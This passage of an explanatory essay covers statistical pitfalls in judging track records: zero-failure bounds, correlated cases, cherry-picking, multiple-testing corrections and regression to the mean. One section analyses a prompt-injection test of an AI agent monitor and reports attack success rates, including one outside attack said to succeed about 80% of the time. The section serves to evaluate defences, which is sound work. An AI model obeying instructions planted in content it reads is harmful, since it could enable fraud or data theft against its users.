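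Some of the 20 forecasts also depended on the same facts. Four concerned the date of the 2010 election, and three of those came from panelists on the same episode. Two more, also from a single episode, were that public opinion could turn in favor of a mining tax. Metaxas and Leigh counted both as correct because support for the tax was strong when they wrote. If they had judged public opinion differently, both would have been wrong, the score would have been 11 out of 20, and the p-value would have been 0.41. The binomial test assumes that outcomes are independent, so it overstates the evidence when one fact decides several of them.

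### After no failures at all

Developers of safety systems often report that nothing went wrong in testing. A clean record still leaves room for failures, and the exact method shows how much. If a system fails with probability *f* on each independent case, the probability of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

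(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, and the bound is therefore about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 3%. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end, which makes its limit about 3.7/*n*.)

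*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the exact version to a check on whether an automated evaluation procedure would report a signal where there was none. The procedure did so for none of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of false signals, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. The paper therefore claims that the rate of false signals is bounded, not that there are none. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but those 54 results reuse the same components, and the paper treats this figure as descriptive only.

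Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same odds formula as above to calculate how far a clean record should change anyone's mind. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful response, the odds shift toward a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, because 520 prompts would often produce no failures at either rate. A clean test is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

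Because the record contains no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that even priors meant to be neutral can produce conflicting estimates. After 72 cases without a failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives an average estimate of 1.4%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.7%. The paper recommends putting real information into the prior, which for a monitor could mean the results of similar monitors.

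### When cases are related

In all these formulas *n* is the number of independent cases. When cases come in groups, such as several forecasts about one election, they carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose each group has *m* cases, and let ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measure how alike the outcomes in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. If one outcome has variance σ², the total for a group has variance *m*σ² from the single outcomes plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. That is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the variance of *m* independent outcomes, so

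effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0, every case counts in full. With ρ at 1, each group counts as one case.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times larger. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

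*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on two tests of language models. For math problems made by changing the details of a shared template, ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates give as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, independent problems. Textbook 95% intervals for such sets contained the true score only about half the time. For coding tasks from the same software repository, ρ was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 chosen at random, close to the formula's 23. The formula is less accurate when a test draws on a small pool of sources. On the math problems, it underestimated the increase in the scores' spread by 13% to 21%.

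### The prompt-injection test of auto mode

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. In 2026 Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test how well auto mode, which includes the monitor, resists such attacks. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have led to serious harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

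The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. Intermediate values of ρ give approximate bounds between these two.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.04 | 529 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.74 | 94 | 3.1% |
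| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The record can't show which row applies, because all 720 outcomes were identical and so there is no variation to measure. Another test suggests that runs of one scenario are far from independent. In its safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, in its reasoning mode and without extra safeguards, 7.03% of the attempts succeeded, but none succeeded in 17 of the scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, all 200 attempts at a scenario would fail only about once in two million times. Even if the other 23 scenarios were all equally vulnerable, ρ would be about 0.06, and the 8,000 attempts would be equivalent to at most about 660 independent ones.

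Whether to use 0.4% or 4% depends mostly on the question. The 0.4% bound applies to how often these same 72 attacks would succeed if repeated, provided that chance alone makes one run differ from the next. For new attacks of the same general kind, which are more relevant to users, the bound to use is 4%, and it holds however similar the ten runs are. Neither bound covers attacks of a different kind. Later that summer, Willison (2026) relayed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an outside researcher's report of one such attack that worked about 80% of the time.

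The zero is also weak evidence about the monitor. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against the Claude models in 0.09% of attempts, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 runs across the three models. If auto mode made no difference, and those two successes were equally likely to occur in any run with or without it, both would have occurred in the runs without it about one time in four. Auto mode also includes a separate scanner that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, so even a clear difference would not have shown how much the monitor contributed.

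A monitor's effect is much easier to measure when a fair number of attacks succeed without it than when almost none do. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access (about 137 of 720 attempts) and 5.83% with Codex's own monitor switched on (about 42 of 720). A different test is somewhat more informative about Claude. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios also had a success rate of zero, but only with auto mode on.

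## What happens when predictors choose which predictions to count?

The binomial test takes the list of predictions as given. Forecasters usually draw up that list themselves, and they can improve their record without getting better at forecasting. They can choose events they find easy to predict, publish only some of their predictions, word predictions so that many outcomes fit, or decide what counts as a hit after they know what happened. People who believe they can see the future provide clear examples of all four.

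### Premonitions and psychics

In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The psychiatrist John Barker persuaded Peter Fairley, science editor of the London *Evening Standard*, to publish an appeal to anyone who had foreseen the disaster, and 76 people replied. Moran (2022), reviewing a book about Barker, points out that the replies had little scientific value because they all came after the event. People can misremember a vague sense of dread as a detailed warning, and those whose nightmares came to nothing had no reason to write in.

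Barker and Fairley then set up the British Premonitions Bureau, which asked readers to send in their premonitions before the events. They time-stamped each one and scored it out of 11, with up to five points for unusualness, five for accuracy and one for timing. One tally has 723 premonitions in 18 months and 18 hits, or 2.5%. The American Scholar's *Crowdsourced Clairvoyance* gives a compatible total of more than 700 in 15 months, though another count is close to 1,000. According to Kinfolk, the bureau published the premonitions that appeared to come true, so a reader who saw only those could not have known that about 97% had failed. Two correspondents supplied 12 of the 18 hits. Whether that is remarkable depends on how many warnings the two of them sent, which a list of hits doesn't show.

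The time stamps didn't stop people from scoring predictions generously afterwards. One of the two correspondents, a switchboard operator named Alan Hencher, warned of a plane crash involving 123 people. Nine days later an airliner crashed near Nicosia and killed 124 people on impact. The numbers are strikingly close, but a points system for accuracy doesn't set in advance how close a prediction must be to count, and a crash with 90 deaths a month later might have earned points too.

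Easy events and vague wording are harder to spot, because each prediction does come true. Australian Skeptics' *Psychic project full results released* covers more than 3,800 predictions that over 200 Australian psychics made between 2000 and 2020. Volunteers judged 11% correct, 53% wrong, 19% too vague to score and 15% "expected", meaning that anyone could have predicted the same. They could not settle the other 2%. About 17% of the clear, non-obvious predictions came true (11 / 64). A psychic who also counted the expected and vague ones as successes could report 46% (45 / 98).

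HR Career's *Psychics strike less than guesses* reports that five of 57 psychics picked the winner of the Melbourne Cup, a horse race. Another correctly said that a "dark brown horse" would win. The project also had a group of non-psychics make predictions for 2017, and 27.2% of those were correct. Unless both groups faced the same questions, the non-psychics may have done better only because they picked easier ones.

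### What hidden failures do to the numbers

Suppose a coin-flipper makes 100 predictions, gets 50 right, and quietly drops 80% of the misses. The published record has 50 hits and 10 misses, an accuracy of 83%. The general rule is simplest in odds:

published odds of a hit = true odds of a hit / share of misses kept

The coin-flipper's true odds are 1 to 1 and the share of misses kept is 0.2, so the published odds are 5 to 1. To average nine out of ten, a coin-flipper has to hide eight of every nine misses. Someone who picks questions easy enough to get 80% right starts at 4 to 1 and has to hide only five of every nine. Different kinds of selection can therefore combine to produce a strong record without any of them being extreme.

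Very few hidden misses are enough to undo the evidence of the invented forecaster's skill. The p-values below are calculated from the full record against a coin-flip baseline.

| Hidden misses | Full record | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 9 of 11 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 9 of 12 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 9 of 13 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 9 of 18 | 0.593 |

With two hidden misses, the p-value is 0.073, so the result is no longer significant at 0.05. This is also the probability that a coin-flipper who makes twelve predictions, and may hide up to two misses, can show at least nine correct out of ten.

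A longer record gives some protection if misses are hard to hide. Someone who publishes 90 correct predictions out of 100 would have to be hiding 59 misses before the p-value for the full record rose above 0.05, and that many misses would be hard to hide. But if the forecaster can hide a fixed share of the misses, a longer record makes a false claim of skill more convincing. A coin-flipper who makes ten predictions and hides 80% of the misses typically shows five correct out of six, with a p-value of 0.11. With 100 predictions and the same share hidden, the coin-flipper typically shows 50 correct out of 60, with a p-value below one in a million.

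*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) proves a version of this for machine learning. A researcher tries a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes only the best results. The improvement on each dataset follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and, if the new algorithm is no better than the old one, a mean of zero. In that case, the best 10 results out of 30 will average about 1.1, while the usual test's significance threshold is 0.52. The best 100 out of 300 will also average about 1.1, but the threshold falls to 0.16. Requiring researchers to report on more datasets therefore doesn't help if they can choose which ones.

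### What can be recovered from a selected record

The most useful thing to find out is *N*, the total number of predictions the forecaster made. If the forecaster published *n* of them and *k* of those were right, the true share of correct predictions lies between *k* / *N*, if all the unpublished predictions were wrong, and (*k* + *N* − *n*) / *N*, if all of them were right. If the invented forecaster numbers the predictions in the newsletter and the numbers run to 15, the full record is between nine of 15 (60%) and 14 of 15 (93%). People mostly hide failures, so the lower figure is the safer guess, and nine of 15 has a p-value of 0.30. Without any idea of *N*, there is no useful lower limit, and a reader can only ask whether the forecaster could plausibly have hidden enough misses to matter.

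Komiyama and Maehara consider three remedies. One is a conservative p-value, which compares the published results with the *best* results that someone without skill would get from the same number of attempts. The 0.073 above is such a p-value, for ten predictions chosen out of twelve. Calculating it requires knowing *N*, and using it makes real but modest improvements very hard to establish.

Another is to require an improvement significantly above some minimum, rather than just above zero, with the minimum set too high for selection alone to reach. Komiyama and Maehara prove that such a minimum exists and that it grows slowly as the reporter discards a larger share of the results. But their formula is too strict to be practical. For the best 10 of 30 results and a 5% risk of error, it requires an improvement of about 22 standard deviations, although the best third averages only 1.1. The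 problem is worse for yes-or-no predictions, because a coin-flipper who publishes well under half of a long record can publish only hits, and no required minimum can rule out a perfect score.

The third remedy, which they prefer, is an inspector who checks the published results against fresh cases that the reporter did not choose. They tried it on 66 real datasets, comparing two standard methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting was better on average, but a reporter could make logistic regression look better, with a p-value of 0.0026, by picking the five datasets most favorable to it. An inspector who drew five datasets at random and compared the two averages detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

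For a forecaster, the inspector's fresh cases would be new questions that the forecaster did not choose. Suppose our nine-out-of-ten forecaster answers ten and gets five right. A drop that large would happen about 7% of the time even if the forecaster's accuracy had not changed, so the result is only suggestive. With ten right out of twenty new questions, that chance falls to about 4%. The inspector needs more cases than in the machine learning example because ten yes-or-no answers carry much less information than the measured improvements did there. Anyone who only wants to know whether the forecaster has skill can ignore the old record and test the new answers against the baseline.

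In the simplest case, a reader can't detect selection from the published predictions alone. If a coin-flipper hides each miss with a probability of 80%, each remaining prediction has a five-in-six chance of being a hit, independently of the others. An honest forecaster who is right five times in six produces the same kind of list.

Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, shows that selection can go undetected in a whole scientific literature in the same way. Researchers often report a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and investigators look for odd shapes in the histogram of published values. Suppose the true effects, measured in standard errors, follow a bell curve around zero, and each researcher makes two independent estimates of the same effect and reports the larger. Each published value is then a bell-curve effect plus the larger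 of two bell-curve errors. An honest literature would produce an identical histogram if its true effects were distributed like the larger of two bell-curve draws and its errors followed a single bell curve. Readers who assumed there was no selection would therefore infer an average effect of about 0.56 standard errors when the real average is zero.

Researchers who try again only when their first result isn't significant create a jump in the histogram at the significance threshold, which a test can find given enough results. But Faridani proves that when true effects are spread over a range and the share of selective reporters is of the order of 1/√*n* among *n* published results (around 1% for 10,000 results), no valid test catches them more often than it raises false alarms. Faridani also proves that the histogram alone can't put an upper limit on how much selection has exaggerated the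 effects. Faridani's test found distortions in a set of 19,155 t-statistics from leading economics journals and none in 17,680 from large medical trials. Given the limits above, the second result can't show that the trials were free of selection.

### Why bold successes mislead

Audiences also choose which predictions to count, remembering the analyst who foresaw the crash and forgetting the ones who were usually about right. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who use all the available information well rarely predict extreme events, because such events are rare. People who overreact to what they have just seen predict them often, so they are sometimes right.

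A made-up example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose quarterly inflation follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters see a signal equal to the true deviation from average plus an error of the same typical size. The careful forecaster predicts half the signal, because on average half of it is error, while the careless one predicts the full signal. Inflation is more than two standard deviations above average in about 2.3% of quarters, and here is how the two forecasters do in those quarters.

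| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme quarters predicted as extreme (recall) | 6% | 63% |
| Extreme predictions that were right (precision) | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, all quarters | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Ranking the two forecasters by their correct extreme calls puts the careless one far ahead, even though that forecaster's average squared error is twice as large. Testing them only on the quarters that turned out extreme would give the same ranking.

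Denrell and Fang found the pattern in quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation that the *Wall Street Journal* had collected. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) explains that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record in the survey. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data was Sung Won Sohn, who had predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

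The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. A critic at Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asked why the study hadn't used a longer or more recent period. Three years of quarterly forecasts contain few extreme events, and the analyst with six is only one person. How much a successful bold prediction tells us about skill also depends on who makes bold predictions. If only well-informed people dare to predict extremes, a bold success is good evidence of skill, so Denrell overstates the argument in saying that such successes don't signal competence at all. Average error may also be the wrong measure for someone who mainly wants warning of a crisis and can tolerate false alarms, as airports do with fog warnings.

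People also give a lot of weight to which side of a line a forecast fell on. In fifteen experiments published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, lay participants generally preferred a forecaster who named the winner of a contest to one who came closer to the final margin. In one experiment, a candidate called Winters won an election by two points. One forecaster had predicted that Winters would win by nine, an error of seven points, and another that the opponent would win by one, an error of three. Participants knew that rain had been likely where Winters had most support, that it would have kept many voters at home, and that it hadn't rained. They still rated the forecaster who picked Winters higher, although luck with the weather had largely decided who won.

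One reader objected that the participants weren't told whether the forecasters had allowed for the rain, which makes it harder to call the participants' choice a mistake. Naming the winner of a single close election is weak evidence that someone will name the next winner, though preferring people who name winners seems reasonable if you only need to know who will win. A record of yes-or-no predictions has the same weakness throughout, because it counts a near miss and a wild miss as the same failure.

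### A dispute over AI forecasts

In May 2022 these problems became the subject of a long argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, began with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. To deserve a reputation for forecasting, according to the post, a person's forecasts must meet four demands:

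- The forecaster registers them in advance.
- They are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened.
- They come with probabilities, so that others can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

The post criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, for being slow to bring forward their dates for advanced AI, but had not published comparable forecasts himself. The post at first accused him of having "claimed" a great track record. Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasts, objected that none of the quotations contained such a claim.

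Yudkowsky replied that one of the mocking remarks was itself a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the Metaculus date had moved about five years earlier, he had asked what the site's forecast would look like in three more years. The question implied that the date would move again, and a month later it did. Two other commenters explained why this is weak evidence. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten the remark. A commenter called artifex argued that a five-year move within three years was likely anyway. Later forecasts supported this argument, as the site's date for general AI soon went from 2036 to 2043 and back to 2038.

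Yudkowsky had also claimed that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how AI would develop. Commenters who went back to the debate found points for both sides. Zack M. Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could read ordinary human writing, a prediction that language models have clearly refuted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky had been right that general methods would beat specialized ones. But he thought the idea of a tiny team taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions. Davis added that people can rationalize a hindsight judgment about whose worldview made events less surprising almost as easily as they can rationalize the worldview itself.

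Several people nevertheless defended informal records. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that a public statement that AI would probably arrive well before 2050, followed by a large move in that direction on Metaculus, justifies a small change of opinion even without exact probabilities, and that most knowledge is built from such small changes. Bensinger also relayed Elizabeth van Nostrand's view that precise forecasts are much harder to fake but suit only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. Someone can be right that a stock is overpriced, for example, without knowing when it will fall. Donald Hobson gave the example of a 1970 prediction that future progress would come in computers and not in rockets, which was clearly right but hard to turn into one precise question. Jotto999 answered that several questions together could have covered it, such as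 computing's share of the economy and the cost of lifting a kilogram into space.

Both sides are partly right, and the likelihood ratio from the previous section shows when. An informal prediction is evidence to the extent that people would also have heard about it if it had failed. If someone makes twenty loose predictions and admirers later quote one that came true, the quotation is almost no evidence of skill, because nearly anyone would get at least one of the twenty right. In the thread, one commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, and another pointed to a public register of bets that listed two losses for him and no wins. A statement that was prominent before anyone knew the outcome, as Bensinger thought the one about 2050 was, deserves some weight.

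Yudkowsky and Christiano had made one forecast that would have been equally visible either way. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given that outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by a ratio of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had published both numbers in the original post, but later added that neither had thought carefully about the question, so it would also be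 reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

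## What if many indicators were tried before one worked?

An analyst who tries many indicators and keeps the best may have found nothing, even if they publish that indicator's complete record. Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 useless indicators, each of which makes ten calls with a 50% chance of being right. Each indicator has an 11/1,024 chance of getting nine or more right, so about eleven will do so on average. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Even with only 65 useless indicators, there is about an even chance that at least one gets nine or more right.

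*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes a swindle that works the same way. A newsletter publisher tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 10,240 people, after ten weeks ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row, with no way of knowing about the other 10,230.

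### Butter, sheep and the Super Bowl

For a deliberately absurd example in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, Leinweber (1995) searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for something that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, over about ten years up to 1993. Butter production in Bangladesh accounted for 75% of the variation in the index. Adding American butter and cheese production raised that to 95%, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 99%. The formula was useless outside the years it was fitted to.

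The search was easier than it looks because the index rose over most of the decade, so any series that also rose steadily would have tracked it fairly well. There were also only eleven yearly values to match, and with that few, five columns of random numbers account for half of the variation on average. In an extreme example, Leinweber used only the date to fit a curve that passed exactly through ten year-end values of the index. The curve's prediction for the end of 1993 was −64,311, when the index was in the mid-400s.

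The Super Bowl indicator is a less obvious case because people have taken it half seriously. The rule is that stocks will rise in a year when a team from the original National Football League wins the American football championship, and fall otherwise. Kiplinger's *Super Bowl Indicator* reports that the rule had a perfect record when the sportswriter Leonard Koppett introduced it in 1978, and that it has been right 41 times out of 57 overall. If the perfect run covered the eleven years from 1967 to 1977, the rule has been right 30 times out of 46 (65%) since then.

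That is worse than always predicting a rise, which would have been right 73% of the time. According to Crossing Wall Street's *The Super Bowl Indicator Has Failed Recently*, the Dow Jones index rose in 37 of the first 51 Super Bowl years. Teams from the old league won 34 of those 51 games. Two unrelated events with these frequencies agree about 58% of the time, and eleven agreements in a row would occur about once in 440 tries. Such a run would be impressive for a rule picked in advance, but much less so for one that emerged from years of people comparing the market with sports results, hemlines and the phases of the moon.

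### Correcting for the number of tries

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by the number of indicators tried. It works because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their individual probabilities. If an analyst tests 1,000 useless indicators, each at a threshold of 0.05 / 1,000, the chance of at least one false finding, called the *familywise error rate*, is at most 5%.

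A perfect ten out of ten has a p-value of 1/1,024, which rises to 0.98 when corrected for a search through 1,000 indicators. The invented forecaster's nine out of ten stays significant at the 5% level only if the search covered four indicators or fewer.

The correction can also be expressed as the number of extra hits required. For a single indicator chosen in advance, five straight hits are enough at the 5% level, since 1/32 is about 0.03. After a search through 1,000 indicators, fifteen are needed, since fourteen give a corrected p-value of 0.06 and fifteen give 0.03. Each doubling of the search adds about one hit to the requirement, and a search through a million indicators would require 25.

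Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni's method by testing the indicators in order, starting with the lowest p-value. With *m* indicators, the first p-value has to be below 0.05 / *m*, the second below 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The threshold can loosen because any indicators accepted before the first useless one are genuine, so the correction only has to allow for the indicators that remain. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never accepts fewer indicators. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it uniformly better.

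Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead proposed limiting the expected share of false findings among all findings. Their procedure also sorts the p-values, but compares the first with 0.05 / *m*, the second with 2 × 0.05 / *m*, the third with 3 × 0.05 / *m*, and so on. It then accepts the last indicator that passes and every indicator above it in the list.

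The methods can disagree even about a short list. Here are five indicators with records of different lengths, tested against a coin flip.

| Record | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
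| 6 of 10 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's method accepts only the first indicator, Holm's accepts two, and Benjamini and Hochberg's accepts three. Someone about to bet a lot of money on one indicator should prefer Holm's method, because a single false finding would be expensive. Benjamini and Hochberg's method, which controls the false discovery rate, suits someone who wants a list of candidates for further testing and can accept a few false findings.

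In a 5% significance test, about five of every 100 useless regressions will pass by chance. Leinweber misstates this as five of every 100 significant regressions being there by chance. If only ten of 1,000 indicators have any skill, about 50 of the useless ones will pass an uncorrected 5% test, and at least five-sixths of the significant results will be false.

### Testing the best of many related indicators

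Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold no matter how the indicators are related, but both methods become too strict when the indicators are similar. If all 1,000 indicators are slight variations on one rule, the analyst has in effect made only a few separate tries, yet Bonferroni's correction still multiplies each p-value by 1,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation, though not for every kind.

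White's *Reality Check* deals with correlation by measuring it from the data. It tests whether the best indicator found in a search beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain:

1. For every indicator and every day, the analyst records how much better or worse the indicator did than the benchmark. The indicator with the highest average is the winner.
2. The analyst builds an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. The days come in short consecutive runs, so that patterns from one day to the next survive. Every indicator gets the same days, which preserves the correlations among them.
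3. For each indicator, the analyst computes the new average and subtracts the real one. This removes any true advantage and leaves only noise. The analyst notes the largest result.
4. After several hundred repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest result was at least as big as the winner's real average.

Two near-identical indicators rise and fall together in the artificial histories, so adding the second barely changes the largest result or the p-value.

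White applied the Reality Check to 3,654 models for predicting the S&P 500, one for each combination of three indicators from a set of 29. Over 758 trading days, the best model got the direction right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when considered alone, but 0.20 under the Reality Check. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 to get about 13, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

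Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the method to 7,846 rules that traders had used to decide when to buy and sell. For contracts on the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned almost 10% a year. Its p-value was 0.04 on its own and 0.90 after correcting for the full set of rules tested.

A rule that survives the correction can still fail later, because the Reality Check accounts for luck in the search but not for changes in the thing being predicted. On a century of Dow Jones data, the best rule was to buy when the index rose above its average for the previous five days and sell when it fell below. It earned 17.2% a year before trading costs, with a corrected p-value below 0.002. It was also the best rule on the data available at the end of 1986, but over the next ten years it earned 2.8% a year,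 which was not significant even without a correction. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that markets may have become more efficient.

### When nobody recorded the search

All of these corrections need a list of what the analyst tried, and the Reality Check also needs each indicator's results. Often nobody has such a list. Sullivan and colleagues point out that traders have experimented with rules for over a century, and that the rules that worked ended up in textbooks while people forgot the rest. A careful researcher who tests a single textbook rule on old prices is therefore testing one selected from a huge number of rules, without knowing how many.

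Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct that search with 7,846 trading rules. They acknowledge that if traders chose from a wider set, the corrected p-values are too low. The error would be serious only if the missing rules behaved very differently from the included ones and none did much better than the best included rule. Their estimate is therefore fairly robust, but it can't be made exact.

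A reader who doesn't know how many indicators were tried can still calculate how many it would take for a record to stop being significant. Under Bonferroni's correction, nine correct predictions out of ten stops being significant after five indicators. Ten out of ten stops being significant after 52, which anyone with a spreadsheet can try in an afternoon, and fifteen out of fifteen after about 1,640.

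Testing the winner on new cases is usually better. An indicator that gets five new calls right in a row has a p-value of 0.03, whether the search covered ten indicators or a million, because the search could not have used outcomes that had not happened yet. A held-out set does the same with old data, as long as nobody uses it during the search. Leinweber warns that each use of the held-out data adds a little more data mining. An analyst who tests 1,000 indicators on it and keeps the best has made it part of the search, so some investment firms keep a further portion of the data inaccessible until the very end.

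Leinweber also recommends running the entire search on random numbers. If the best indicator from that search looks about as good as the one from the real search, the real one is probably worthless.

### Why the best results slip back

A result that someone selected for being extreme will usually be less extreme the next time. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because extreme results tend to combine real differences with luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. For a forecaster from a group with a known average, the best guess at true accuracy is roughly

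average + *w* × (observed score − average)

Here *w* is the variance of true accuracy in the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose the forecasters in a group are right 60% of the time on average, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On ten questions, luck contributes a standard deviation of about 15 points, so *w* is only about 0.09. We should then expect a forecaster who got nine out of ten right to get about 63% right in future. For a forecaster who got 90 out of 100 right, *w* is about 0.5 and the expected accuracy is about 75%.

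*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, November 2026) demonstrated the effect on SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents do better with "agent skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. The packages helped on average but appeared to do harm on some tasks, and other researchers had begun to propose rules for leaving them out. Each comparison of one agent setup on one task used at most three runs with the package and three without.

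Zhang and Long took the 1,202 comparisons that had at least two runs with the package and two without, and randomly set aside one run of each kind from each comparison. Using the remaining runs, they selected the comparisons in which the agent scored at least 80% without the package. In those remaining runs, the package appeared to lower the score by 16.1 percentage points. In the runs set aside from the same comparisons, it lowered the score by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

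In their explanation, an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the package. It will pass all three runs without the package 34% of the time. Selecting high scores without the package picks out these lucky results, and the package can then only look useless or harmful because the score without it is already 100%.

Luck may not explain every loss. When Zhang and Long selected comparisons that showed an apparent loss, the average loss fell from 56.2 points to 9.9 in the held-out runs, but the interval around 9.9 excluded zero. They also tested 83 tasks separately, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%, and found 26 significant effects, all gains. The lack of significant losses is weak evidence that no package does harm, because with three runs of each kind, a loss would have to exceed about 24 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

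They then tested a rough approximation of one proposed rule, which loaded a package only if the agent scored below 80% without it. When they replayed the recorded runs, the rule seemed to gain 2.9 points over always loading the package. But it gained 4.5 points when they shuffled the labels "with" and "without" so that the packages could make no difference, so the evaluation method alone could produce the improvement. On held-out runs, the rule gained 0.1 points.

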